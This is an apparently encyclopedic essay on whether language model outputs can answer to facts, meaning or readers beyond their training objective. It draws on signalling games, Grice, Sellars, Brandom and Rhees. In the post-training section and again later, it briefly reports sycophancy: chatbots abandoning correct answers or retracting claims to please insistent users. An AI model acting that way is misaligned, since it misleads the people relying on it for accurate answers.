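# Whether language model outputs can be answerable to meaning beyond their training function

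## What language models are trained to do, and what it would mean for their words to answer to more

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. If someone asks one of them for the capital of Spain, it will almost certainly produce the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) takes this example from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. The sentence is true, in ordinary English, and useful to someone who wanted to know. Developers got the model to produce it without programming in a table of capitals. They adjusted the model until it scored well at continuing text, and then until its answers satisfied people and passed automatic checks.

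Philosophers dispute whether a language model's sentence about Spain can be answerable to anything beyond the scores used to train the model, such as the facts about Spain, the meaning of the words, or the person who asked. Some think the sentence is no more a claim about Spain than a pattern in the sand would be. Others think it is as good an English sentence as any in an encyclopedia, whatever produced it. Much of the disagreement starts from what training does, so this section describes training first.

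### From text to probabilities

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. German words are split more. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a paper by Einstein whose twelve-word German title becomes 27 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. In another of the textbook's examples, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Writing "Madrid is the capital of Spain" takes about six repetitions of these steps.

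Pretraining, in which the model first learns to predict text, uses the same step on documents that already exist. The model assigns its probabilities, the software looks up which token actually came next, and the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose a document contains the Madrid sentence, and the model's probabilities (invented here for illustration) run like this:

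| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Madrid is | the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Madrid is the | capital | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Madrid is the capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Madrid is the capital of | Spain | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 0.85. A probability of 1 on "Spain" would have given a loss of 0 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 would have given a loss of 4.61. The software then shifts each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Jurafsky and Martin point out that only the probability of the actual next token enters the sum.

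The loss formula has no term for whether a statement is true. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a model able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Suppose "The capital of Spain is" occurs a hundred times in that text, 97 times before "Madrid" and three times before "Barcelona" (perhaps in pupils' wrong answers). A model that assigns the two words probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has an average loss of 0.135 there. A model that assigns them 0.999 and 0.001 is closer to the truth about Spain but has a higher loss, 0.208.

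The Barcelona case shows only which way the loss pushes when text and fact differ. They seldom differ about Spain's capital, because people who write about Spain mostly know it. Most long stretches of text also occur only once, so a real model has no table of frequencies to copy and has to generalise. Jurafsky and Martin think a model gains knowledge through prediction, since it has to learn who wrote the book to do well on the words after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

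The output also depends on the random pick, which operators control with a setting called temperature. Changing the temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities without changing the model's weights. At half the normal temperature, the 3-in-100 chance of "Barcelona" falls to about 1 in 1,000, and at double the normal temperature it rises to about 15 in 100.

### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it often fails to answer questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early model of this kind. GPT-2 continued the sentence, mentioning a president who resigned under fire and an election to Congress in 1887.

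Post-training turns such a model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples, often hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. One example might pair the question about Spain with the Madrid sentence. The loss is the one described above, but it counts only the response. Developers also train the model on preferences. People or other models compare two responses, and a reward function pushes the model toward the kind they chose. Developers also train it on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer.

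Any of these could favour the Madrid sentence because it is true, but each can favour other things too. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a preference dataset that asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response was "Yes", and the chosen one asserted that all processed food sold in bottles in the US is called a "smoothie". One of their checkable tasks asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda, and the check is only that the reply contains one of three set phrases, such as "My answer is yes". Stone and Stojnić point out that a reward model scores a text in a conversation, and that nothing guarantees it will consistently favour texts that convey one particular proposition. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user, including by giving up correct answers when challenged. For example, a chatbot may change its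 answer from Madrid to Barcelona if the user insists. Still, people who compare answers often mark down the false one, so the facts have some influence on the reward. It is harder to say how much influence they have and whether it is the right sort.

### The redescription fallacy

The training function of an output, or of a state inside the model, is what training selected it to do, such as predicting the next token or earning reward. It is tempting to go straight from there to a description of the whole system. Jurafsky and Martin themselves remark that answering questions and following instructions are "all just predicting tokens". A reader who commented on Piper's column made the same point with more heat: later training shifts the probabilities, but the model remains a next-token predictor at every stage. As an account of the procedure this is right. Every word of the Madrid sentence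 came out of the loop. The trouble begins when someone leans on the "just":

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all that the model does.
3. Nothing that only predicts tokens can reason, refer or state a fact.
4. So the model can do none of these things.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, at least when its conclusion is about capacities such as reasoning. They argue that the step to line 2 leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

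That second mistake confuses a system's training objective, its function, and a full description of it. The objective is the score that developers used to adjust the weights. The function of a state or output is what it came to be there for, and philosophers have rival theories of how a thing acquires a function. A full description would cover everything the system does and how it does it. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives an example in which "it predicts the next token" is a true but almost uninformative description of a mechanism. A line break is a token, so predicting where a line will end is next-token prediction. When researchers at Anthropic looked at how Claude does this, they found that the model tracks features such as the position in the line along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates those curves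 to compare one quantity with another.

Functions can also change. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the makers then added colours and moulds, turning it into a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but as far as the philosophers can tell, the makers have not reworked it for that use, so it is still a water displacer. On their account, a thing gains a new function when it is used in a new way and then developed further; use alone is not enough. Post-training is further development, so on this account language models, like Play-Doh, have gained a new function.

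*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites findings that common post-training methods mostly make a model more likely to give a useful answer on the first try, and do not fundamentally extend its reasoning. These findings would count against the view that post-training created the abilities. They weaken the Play-Doh argument less, because Play-Doh was already soft when it was a wallpaper cleaner, and its makers later began selecting for different properties.

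Line 3 is a separate premise that needs its own defence. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that a mechanism for predicting words might, in principle, also use meanings. Someone can therefore accept line 2 as a loose remark about procedure and still reject the conclusion.

A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and the charge of fallacy doesn't apply to arguments that use mathematics or experiment to derive a particular limit from the objective or the architecture. Millière and Buckner mention proofs about what a transformer, the standard design for these models, can compute under various constraints. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also distinguishes training on next tokens, where the model always receives the correct preceding text, from generating token by token, where the model builds on its own earlier choices. It traces certain failures to next-token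 prediction rather than to the transformer. The charge also leaves open whether predicting text could give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world outside the text. Millière and Buckner think that, on the face of it, it could not.

It also doesn't address an objection that has little to do with prediction, which is that a model cannot commit itself to a claim or take responsibility for it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) sorts out the claims behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that stitch word sequences together without reference to meaning. The post argues that most of these claims have been refuted or weakened, but counts this objection among those that survive. The objection would apply even to a system that reasoned flawlessly.

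### What the sentence means and what someone means by it

Suppose two football supporters are arguing about why Barcelona keep losing penalty decisions, and one says, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." He means that the referees favour the capital's club, but the sentence doesn't mean that. Sentence meaning is what a sentence means in a language, whoever produces it, while speaker meaning is what someone means by producing it on an occasion. The philosopher Paul Grice emphasised the difference between what words mean and what people do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" means only that the man has no conviction so far, though a listener will usually gather that one is likely.

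What a speaker means and what the words mean can also differ by accident. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The doctor didn't mean to give her an instruction, yet the nurse can fairly say that she followed the one she received.

Stone and Stojnić argue that the Madrid sentence has its usual meaning when Claude produces it, and they set aside whether Claude means anything by it. This separation is contested, because Grice and his followers explain sentence meaning through what speakers intend. But without some distinction of this kind, readers can mistake an argument that the model means nothing for an argument that its sentence isn't true.

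### Assessable, guided, accountable

"Answerable" loosely means subject to a standard, and it covers at least three situations. An output is *assessable* if others can judge it by the standard. It is *guided* if it is produced, kept or withdrawn partly because it meets or fails the standard. A producer is *accountable* if others can hold it to what it said, and it can stand by the claim, justify it or take it back. The ordering is this reference's own and runs from least to most demanding for the producer.

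A thermometer that reads 21 degrees in an 18-degree room is wrong, and anyone with a better thermometer can establish that, so its reading is assessable. The reading is not guided, even though the temperature causes it, because a wrong reading stays on the display if the mechanism sticks. A thermometer that tested itself against melting ice and blanked its display when it was a degree out would be guided in a small way, so guidance does not require a mind.

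Suppose an owner has taught a parrot to say "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Listeners who treat the noise as English can assess it and find it true. But the parrot is guided by the sound and by the food it gets for a good imitation. It would keep saying the sentence even if Spain moved its capital to Seville.

A student reciting a list of capitals is a more mixed case. She repeats any misprint in the list, and she depends on whoever compiled it to have got the facts right. A teacher can hold her responsible for having learned the list, but not quite for its being true, since she doesn't vouch for it when she recites it. If someone interrupts to ask whether a capital is really correct, she can begin to vouch for her answer.

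A witness under oath is accountable for his testimony because lawyers can cross-examine him, he can correct himself, and a court can punish him for lying. An honest and careful witness is also guided by the facts. A perjurer isn't, but he is just as accountable, so accountability doesn't require guidance by the facts. anotherpanacea's *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses a lawyer who filed a brief citing a case that a model had made up. The profession could discipline her precisely because she hadn't checked. On this account, the model has no professional position to lose and no independent route by which the world constrains a claim before it reaches the reader. Connecting the model to a database of cases would supply the route but not the position, which is a good reason to name guidance and accountability separately.

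A claim that an output is answerable must also specify what it answers to. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" answers to the *facts* if its standing depends on which city is the capital. It answers to *sense* if its standing depends on what the words mean. A model that produces the sentence and then denies that Spain has a capital has made an error whatever the facts are, because it has contradicted itself. The sentence answers to *people* if its standing depends on what the reader asked and needs. It is true and makes sense, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where to fly to visit the Alhambra. Answering to people also differs from pleasing them, since a sycophantic model can win a reader's approval without giving them what they need.

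When a language model produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", is the output answerable only to its training function, meaning how well it continues text or earns reward? Or is it also answerable to the facts, to the meaning of its words, or to the people who read it? In each case, is there only a standard by which we can assess the output, does that standard also guide what the model produces, or is the model itself accountable for meeting it?

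## The difference between a signal and something said

A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast has failed at its job, but it hasn't said anything false about the kitchen. If a language model's sentence about Madrid is like the alarm's noise, it can succeed or fail only at the function training gave it. If it is more like a witness's statement, people can also ask whether it is true and what follows from it.

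A sign is a signal when it meets three conditions. A sender produces it in some circumstances and not in others. A receiver acts differently because of it. And natural selection, learning or agreement keeps both habits going because the receiver's act has suited the circumstances often enough. The signal fails when the sender produces it in the wrong circumstances or the receiver responds wrongly. Measles spots aren't signals, because although doctors act on them, the doctors' response isn't why patients get spots. A shout of "Fire!" meets all three conditions, so something said can also be a signal, but a mere signal has no other role.

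### One lantern or two

In 1775 Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in a Boston church tower to show how British troops were leaving the city, one for land and two for sea. The philosopher David Lewis used the story in *Convention* (1969), which introduced signalling games. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger 2007) analyses the smallest such game, which has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. In Revere's case, the sexton sees which of two equally likely routes the troops take and hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares for one route. Both men score 1 if Revere prepares for the right route and 0 otherwise.

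Each man has four possible plans, which gives these average scores:

| Sexton's plan | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if land, two if sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two if land, one if sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the historical plans (top left), Revere prepares for the right route whichever way the troops go. If he alone reverses his plan, he is wrong every time. If either man does the same thing whatever he sees, Revere is right half the time.

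Lewis called the two combinations that score 1 signalling systems. In either system, if only one man changes his plan, the score falls to 1/2 or 0, so neither has a reason to change. The two systems are equally good, since swapping "one lantern" and "two lanterns" turns one into the other. The choice between them is arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most theories that explain something by convention share this idea of equally good alternatives.

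The first signallers could not have agreed on a code in words, as Revere did, because they had no words yet. Bertrand Russell joked about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. Lewis thought that rational players could do without an agreement if one system stood out and they all knew enough about the game and each other. Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, objects that so much shared knowledge may already require communication, and turns to evolution instead. He proves that in a population where better-scoring plans spread, states with no communication are always unstable. Some populations reach only partial communication, but random drift can move them out of it, while a perfect signalling system survives drift. *David Lewis in the Lab* reports experiments in which small groups playing this kind of game quickly settled on what the signals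 meant without an agreement, though less reliably when there were more than two states or when one state was more likely than another.

What does one lantern mean, then, in Revere's system? "They are coming by land" is a fair translation, and so is "Prepare for land". Before he looks, Revere should give the land route a probability of 1/2, and afterwards a probability of 1. In information theory that is a gain of log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. An observer who knows both plans and sees the lantern also gains 1 bit about what Revere will do. Nothing in the game favours the translation about the troops over the one about Revere's preparations, and there is an argument that nothing could:

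1. Within the game, a signal's content can only be something that affects how well the players do.
2. How well they do depends only on which state comes before each signal and which act comes after it.
3. So a signal's content within the game is its pairing with a state and an act.

The qualification "within the game" matters because the real sexton surely did mean something by his lanterns. Lewis himself argued that people who signal by convention mean something in a full sense. But the sexton meant something because of what he knew and intended, and the game requires neither knowledge nor intention, since bacteria could play it and get the same scores.

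### Monkeys and bees

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. *Signaling*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives these calls as the famous example of communication in which each signal has one meaning, such as "hawk!", "leopard!" or "snake!". Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested this in 1980 by playing recorded calls to wild vervets when no predator was around. At the leopard call, monkeys on the ground tended to run up trees. At the eagle call they looked up or ran for cover, and at the snake call they looked down. This is Lewis's game with a third state, signal and act, and the leopard call could mean "up the tree!" just as well as "leopard!".

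The honeybee's dance is a richer signal. A bee that has found food runs across the comb in a straight line, waggling, then circles back and repeats the run. Karl von Frisch worked out in the 1940s that the angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and that a longer run means more distant food. In the 1970s James Gould showed that other bees use this code. He painted over the small light-sensing eyes on top of some dancers' heads and put a lamp in the hive. The painted bees ignored the lamp and danced by gravity, while the unpainted bees following them took the lamp for the sun and flew off in the wrong direction.

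A dance can direct bees to a place that no bee has danced about before, so producing new messages isn't enough to make something speech. Bees also do something that looks like contradicting each other. James Nieh found in 2010 that bees which had met danger at a feeding place would butt dancers advertising that place, and the dancers tended to stop. But this signal only stops a dance, and doesn't distinguish "there's no food there" from "there's food there, but also a spider".

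### Spots, bells and intentions

Paul Grice's paper "Meaning" (1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". A patient's spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake and there are empty seats. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. He added that someone, usually the conductor, means something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by the spots.

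Vervet alarm calls don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A leopard call given when there is no leopard is still a leopard call, which makes it unlike measles spots, but it is far from clear that the monkey meant anything by it. The possibility of error therefore can't be what separates speech from signals, because having a function is enough to make error possible.

Grice explained non-natural meaning by intention. A speaker means something when he intends his audience to believe it partly because they recognise this intention. In Grice's example, Mr X could learn from a photograph that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X, even if someone had left the photograph lying about by accident. He could learn this from a drawing only if he thought the artist was trying to tell him something. On this account the bee's dance is like the photograph, because it affects the other bees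 whether or not they recognise any intention behind it.

### Fitting a pattern and obeying a rule

Wilfrid Sellars approached speech through rules. "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) opens with a puzzle:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey the rules for its words.
2. To obey a rule, someone must understand a sentence that states it.
3. That sentence belongs to a language.
4. So nobody can learn a language without already knowing one.

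Children do learn a first language, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. Sellars rejected premise 1 because behaviour can fit a rule in different ways. A cat that types "cat" by walking over a keyboard merely conforms to the rules of spelling, whereas a pupil who writes "receive" while thinking "i before e except after c" obeys one. Sellars described an intermediate case, pattern-governed behaviour, in which each step happens because it belongs to a pattern, even if the one acting doesn't know the pattern.

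In Sellars's example, a bee today turns and waggles because those movements are parts of a dance. That wasn't why the first bees to dance made them, but the wiring that produced the whole pattern helped bees survive, so natural selection spread it. Training can play the same role for a child learning language. Adults who know the rules encourage and correct her until she says the right sentences in the right places. Some of these sentences respond to what she sees, as when a tomato prompts "This is red". Some follow from other sentences, and some lead to action.

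The idea of pattern-governed behaviour explains how speech can start without a prior language. It is less useful as a test for speech, because dancing bees and fluent speakers both show such behaviour. Only the speakers can state the rules, criticise each other's use of them and change them.

### The parrot and the reporter

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), which builds on Sellars's work, Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and only then. A person beside it reports red things just as reliably, yet only the person seems to be saying that something is red. Greater reliability can't explain the difference, since the parrot is as reliable as the person. Iron also rusts reliably in wet conditions, but nobody thinks it is classifying those conditions as wet.

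Brandom's answer is that the reporter knows her way around the inferences. If something is red, it is coloured and it isn't green all over, and if it is scarlet, it is red. She can give "That's red" as a reason for something else, or give reasons for it. The parrot's squawk doesn't lead it to any conclusion or rule anything out. Inferentialism is the view that words get their meaning from such roles in reasoning. (Brandom also thinks that an assertion commits the speaker to its consequences, which is a further demand.)

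### Four hard cases

Cheney and Seyfarth describe a low-ranking vervet named Kitui, who gave leopard calls when a strange male tried to approach his group. There was no leopard, and the stranger stayed up his tree. Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground, still calling. On Grice's account, a liar wants his audience to recognise that he is telling them something. Kitui's ruse could work without that, as long as the stranger reacted to leopard calls, so it need not have been a lie. Kitui also does badly on Brandom's test, because anyone who grasped what the call implied would have seen that walking across open ground counted against it.

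A dog trained to sit when it smells explosives is a clearer case. Its behaviour is pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, because it was trained to follow a pattern by a handler who could state the rule. The handler can draw conclusions from the sitting about what is in a suitcase, but the dog cannot.

Toddlers are a harder case for both Grice's account and Brandom's. A toddler who says "dog" at the sight of a cat probably has no intentions about how her father will recognise her intentions. Most children under four fail the standard tests of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. The toddler also draws few conclusions from "dog". Taken strictly, both accounts would put her first words nearer to a parrot's than to her father's, which seems wrong, or at least too tidy. Her father says "No, that's a cat", and in time she stops calling cats dogs. It would be more natural to say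 that she has begun to speak and that the inferences come by degrees, but then there may be no sharp line that puts a language model on one side or the other.

A recorded announcement that the 9.15 to Leeds isn't running raises a different problem. The loudspeaker has no intentions and can't infer anything, yet the passengers have been told something, and if it is false they can complain to the railway company. Many stations now assemble such sentences automatically from recorded pieces, so perhaps nobody ever spoke or even thought of this one. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. That fits the station, where the railway company is responsible for the announcement. It also means that a sentence can tell people something even though the device producing it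 fails every test so far.

### Where a language model falls

It is hard to call a model's sentences mere signals, because nobody acts on its predictions in pretraining, so they have no receiver. Post-training is closer to Lewis's game, since people respond to the model's answers and their preferences shape how it answers. Even so, no single act goes with "Madrid is the capital of Spain" the way climbing a tree goes with the leopard call. One reader may use the sentence to fill in a crossword and another to book a flight. What a reader should do with it depends on everything else she believes and wants, so its content can't be a pairing with an act. But this argument would hold even if a parrot produced the sentence, so it doesn't settle whether the model says anything by producing it.

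Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats the answer as relative to a theory of language. On Grice's theory, it depends on whether the model has intentions towards its readers, which philosophers dispute. On Sellars's scheme, the model does more than conform by accident, because training kept the settings that reproduced the patterns of human writing, much as natural selection kept the wiring that produced the bees' dance. The model can also change what it writes because of a stated rule, such as "Answer without using the letter e", which no bee can do. This looks like obeying the rule, unless the instruction is only another stimulus that training has attached to a response.

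By Brandom's test, a model looks like the parrot turned round. The parrot responds to red things and can't draw a single conclusion. A model trained only on text has never responded to a red thing, but if someone tells it that a barn is scarlet, it can work out that the barn is red and isn't green, and explain why. Ryan Simonelli builds a defence of language models on this ability in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work:

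1. To have a concept is to have mastered the inferential role of an expression.
2. Training on linguistic data is in principle enough for that mastery.
3. So a model trained on nothing but text can in principle have concepts, and understand what it is saying.

Whether a text-only model is missing part of the role of "red" depends on which inferences count. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) describes a strong inferentialism, which most readers attribute to Brandom, that includes the steps from perception to sentences and from sentences to action. Hyper-inferentialism admits only rules that relate sentences to other sentences. For a strong inferentialist, the model is missing part of the role of "red", and the parrot is missing the rest. For a hyper-inferentialist, the model need not be missing anything. The difference matters less for "prime number" than for "red", since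 nobody learns primes by their look. It also matters less for models that take in images as well as text.

Critics of this defence can grant that a model tracks inferences very well and still deny that it is bound by them. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, makes this reply using Brandom's own objection to regularism, the idea that being correct is just being regular. Many people regularly write "accomodate", but it is still a misspelling, so a regularity, however exact, doesn't make anything correct or incorrect. Sambrotta argues that models learn only statistical norms about which words go together, whereas children learn among people who treat them as committed to what they say, and who challenge and correct them. He concludes that models simulate assertion. He also rejects the compromise of grouping models with early language learners, because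 he thinks models lack even a partial grasp of the norms of inference.

The part about statistics is the weaker half of this argument, since it comes close to the redescription fallacy. Sellars's child also starts with trained habits and no idea of a norm. The part about being bound is harder to answer, and a distinction in Brandom's *Reasoning and Representing* (2025) helps make it precise. Following Gilbert Harman, Brandom separates implication, which holds between sentences, from inferring, which is something people do. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "The capital of Spain is in Andalusia" together imply that Madrid is in Andalusia. Someone who notices this should give up the second sentence rather than accept the conclusion, but the implication itself doesn't determine which sentence to drop.

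Listing what follows from a sentence shows a grasp of implication, but to be bound by the inference, a speaker also has to change what she accepts or rejects. Chatbots often withdraw a claim when a user points out a contradiction, and then the sense of the words is guiding the output, as it does not for a parrot. But a sycophantic retraction may read just as well as one that responds to the contradiction itself. The correction also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user may get the same mistake unless the product stores a note of it. A toddler can retain a correction in a way the model does not, although people with severe amnesia also forget corrections and can still say things.

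People may have to supply what is missing. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models generate candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, and humans determine what standing those moves have. Pete Wolfendale's view, quoted in the title of Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, gives the models more credit. Chess offers a rough parallel. A chess program's move can be illegal or checkmate whether or not the program cares about winning. But if someone uses the program to cheat in a tournament, the organisers disqualify the person.

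## Whether speaking presupposes a speaker's life

Someone who moves a bishop isn't telling his opponent anything, although the opponent can judge whether the move is legal and whether it is good. Hertzberg (2023), in *Rush Rhees*, quotes a note in which the philosopher Rush Rhees makes this point about chess. Rhees thought that a person could make all the right moves with words and still not be speaking. If he is right, a language model can make excellent moves in the game of giving reasons without saying anything.

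Rhees (1905–1989), who taught at Swansea, was a pupil and close friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein and one of his three literary executors. He admired Wittgenstein's later work more than any other philosophy of his century, but he objected to an example near the start of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

### Four words on a building site

Wittgenstein asks his readers to imagine a builder and an assistant whose language has four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", one for each kind of stone they work with. When the builder calls out a word, the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein later suggests that this could be the whole language of a tribe, whose children learn it by training.

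The example is partly a concession to St Augustine, who described learning to speak as learning which words name which objects. Hertzberg, in *Rhees on the Unity of Language*, takes Wittgenstein to be replying that if all words did name objects, our language would be as poor as the one in the example. Even then, pointing at a slab wouldn't teach a child what to do when someone shouted "Slab!", and he would have to learn the work as well.

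Wittgenstein expected the objection that such a language is incomplete. He asked whether ours was complete before chemists added their symbols, and how many houses make a town. In section 19 of the *Investigations* he mentions languages made up only of orders and reports in battle, or only of questions and ways of answering yes or no. *But What About This?* quotes Baker and Hacker, two of his commentators, who take him to mean that any language game (any activity in which people use words) is complete. The essay treats this dogmatic reading as a first impression. Rhees emphasized another remark in the same section, that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life.

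The builders are playing Lewis's signalling game, with four states, signals and acts where Revere's lanterns had two of each. If the builder needs each kind of stone equally often, an assistant who ignored the calls would bring the right one a quarter of the time, and each call carries 2 bits of information. "Slab!" could be translated equally well as "I need a slab" or "Bring a slab".

### Rhees's objection

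Rhees answered in a paper called "Wittgenstein's Builders" (1960) and in notes that appeared after his death. He could imagine people with a tiny vocabulary. He couldn't imagine that people who used it only to give these orders at work, and otherwise never spoke, would be speaking a language. He never set the objection out in steps, but it can be put like this:

1. Learning to speak is learning to tell people things and to follow what they tell you.
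2. What someone tells you gets its sense partly from its bearing on other things that he and other people say and do.
3. When someone tells you something, there is a difference between meaning it and pretending or deceiving.
4. A skill in producing words and responding to them can exist without any of this.
5. A tribe that has only the four calls has only such a skill.
6. So its members never tell each other anything, and their calls are signals.

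Rhees wrote that if a child had learned only to make up sentences and utter them, "I should never ask him anything". You can ask a child who can speak where she left her shoes. She may answer badly, since Rhees allows that children learn what it makes sense to say "however fumblingly". His account accommodates toddlers more easily than Grice's or Brandom's, because it requires only that a speaker has begun to learn this, not that her intentions or inferences are fully developed.

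Cockburn, in *Rush Rhees*, gives an example that helps with the second premise. Suppose you say that John isn't to blame, and a friend agrees. If she goes on treating him as the culprit, and next week talks as though the conversation never happened, you may wonder what her agreement amounted to. Nothing like this can happen on the building site, where the assistant can't point out that yesterday's slab was cracked or ask why the builder wants another.

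Logicians don't study these connections. In *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Discourse*, Rhees (1998) argues that language has the unity of dialogue, which is looser than the unity of a calculus but makes language more than a family of separate games. He describes a "hubbub" of conversations that get in each other's way, rather than one great conversation in which everyone takes part.

The third premise requires only that honesty and deceit be different things, not that anyone be honest. A builder could call "Slab!" when he needs nothing, just to make the assistant work, but this would be a trick like those Kitui the vervet played with his leopard calls. The builder wouldn't be pretending that anything is so, because his calls aren't statements.

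Hertzberg contrasts a dog trained to signal narcotics with a child taught to say "I'm thirsty". The training has worked if the dog signals whether or not it feels like it, whereas the teaching has worked when the child says the words unprompted because she is thirsty. Hertzberg thinks philosophers leave out this self-expression when they treat language as a technique.

Rhees would probably have disliked the numbered list. He warned against treating a child's sense of how remarks bear on one another as a prior condition for her conversation, since she gets that sense by trying to converse. So the first three premises describe what speaking is like, rather than list parts that an engineer would have to install before any speaking could start.

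### A French lesson and a quarrel with the sophists

Rhees also imagined a teacher who helps a pupil with French by holding a sham conversation in it. The pupil might say that her brother is a dentist in Lyon, and it wouldn't matter whether she had a brother. Her sentences mean what they usually mean, and the teacher can correct them, so they can be assessed for sense. But she isn't accountable for their truth, because the question of whether she means them and will stand behind them doesn't come up. Rhees thought that if speaking were only a matter of playing a game correctly, every conversation would be close to this one.

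The French lesson depends on both people being able to set the exercise aside. If the pupil said in French that she was about to faint, and looked faint, a decent teacher would stop correcting her and fetch a chair.

Rhees drew a second comparison from Plato's dispute with the sophists. The sophists, as he understood them, held that to speak intelligibly is to speak effectively, so that I have made myself understood if I have got you to agree to what I wanted, whether or not I was sincere. Plato insisted on a distinction between understanding and what merely passes for it, and Rhees agreed. He thought that people fully understand what someone tells them only when they learn from it. Hertzberg suggests that this learning includes coming to see things differently and learning about the speaker.

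### Hammers, words and training

Wittgenstein compared words to the tools in a toolbox. Rhees distrusted the comparison because it suggests that each word has a function. Cockburn uses the example of a hammer to explain this doubt. People use hammers as paperweights and to prop windows open, but everyone knows what a hammer is for, because people make hammers for a purpose. Nobody made the word "red" or "untidy" for a purpose in that way, so a list of everything people do with "red" doesn't show which uses belong to the word's meaning.

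Cockburn's own example is "pain". Two friends agree that John is in pain and that they must help him. One of them would barely notice a tramp in the same state, and would think it ridiculous to miss dinner to help him. Cockburn isn't sure there is an answer, in the abstract, to whether the friends mean the same thing by "pain". But he thinks the difference between them limits where their conversation about John could go.

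A language model's outputs are more like the hammer, since developers selected the processes that produce them to serve an end. The words in those outputs are different, because a word like "red" was in use for centuries before anyone trained a model. So even if the training function completely settled what a model's output is for, it wouldn't settle what "red" means. That leaves open what connection the model has with the life in which the word got its meaning.

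Cockburn grants that some talk is almost purely functional. If you ask for a coffee and the coffee comes, there is no further question whether you and the waitress were really in contact. Much of what people ask of chatbots is like ordering coffee, and Rhees's worries hardly apply to those requests.

Rhees held that speaking makes sense if living makes sense, though Hertzberg admits he has no clear interpretation of this. The argument about Wittgenstein's builders needs only a modest reading, on which remarks have a point because things matter to the people who make them. A being to whom nothing mattered would have nothing to say, however good its grammar. A more ambitious reading is that people can speak only if their lives have some meaning as a whole. That can't be right, because people in despair often describe their despair very well.

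### In defence of the builders

Norman Malcolm, another pupil of Wittgenstein's, disagreed with Rhees about the builders. *Wittgenstein, Rush Rhees, and the Measure of Language* (2006) reports that he asked about their humanity. He thought that language grows out of instinctive behaviour. A baby reaches for the bottle it is always fed from, and rejects the same bottle at the first taste of chalk-water, without having formed a theory about milk. Malcolm thought that words gradually emerge from behaviour like this in a child, though not in a cat. If so, the fifth premise is too hasty, because besides their skill with four calls, the builders have all the behaviour that human beings have before they have words.

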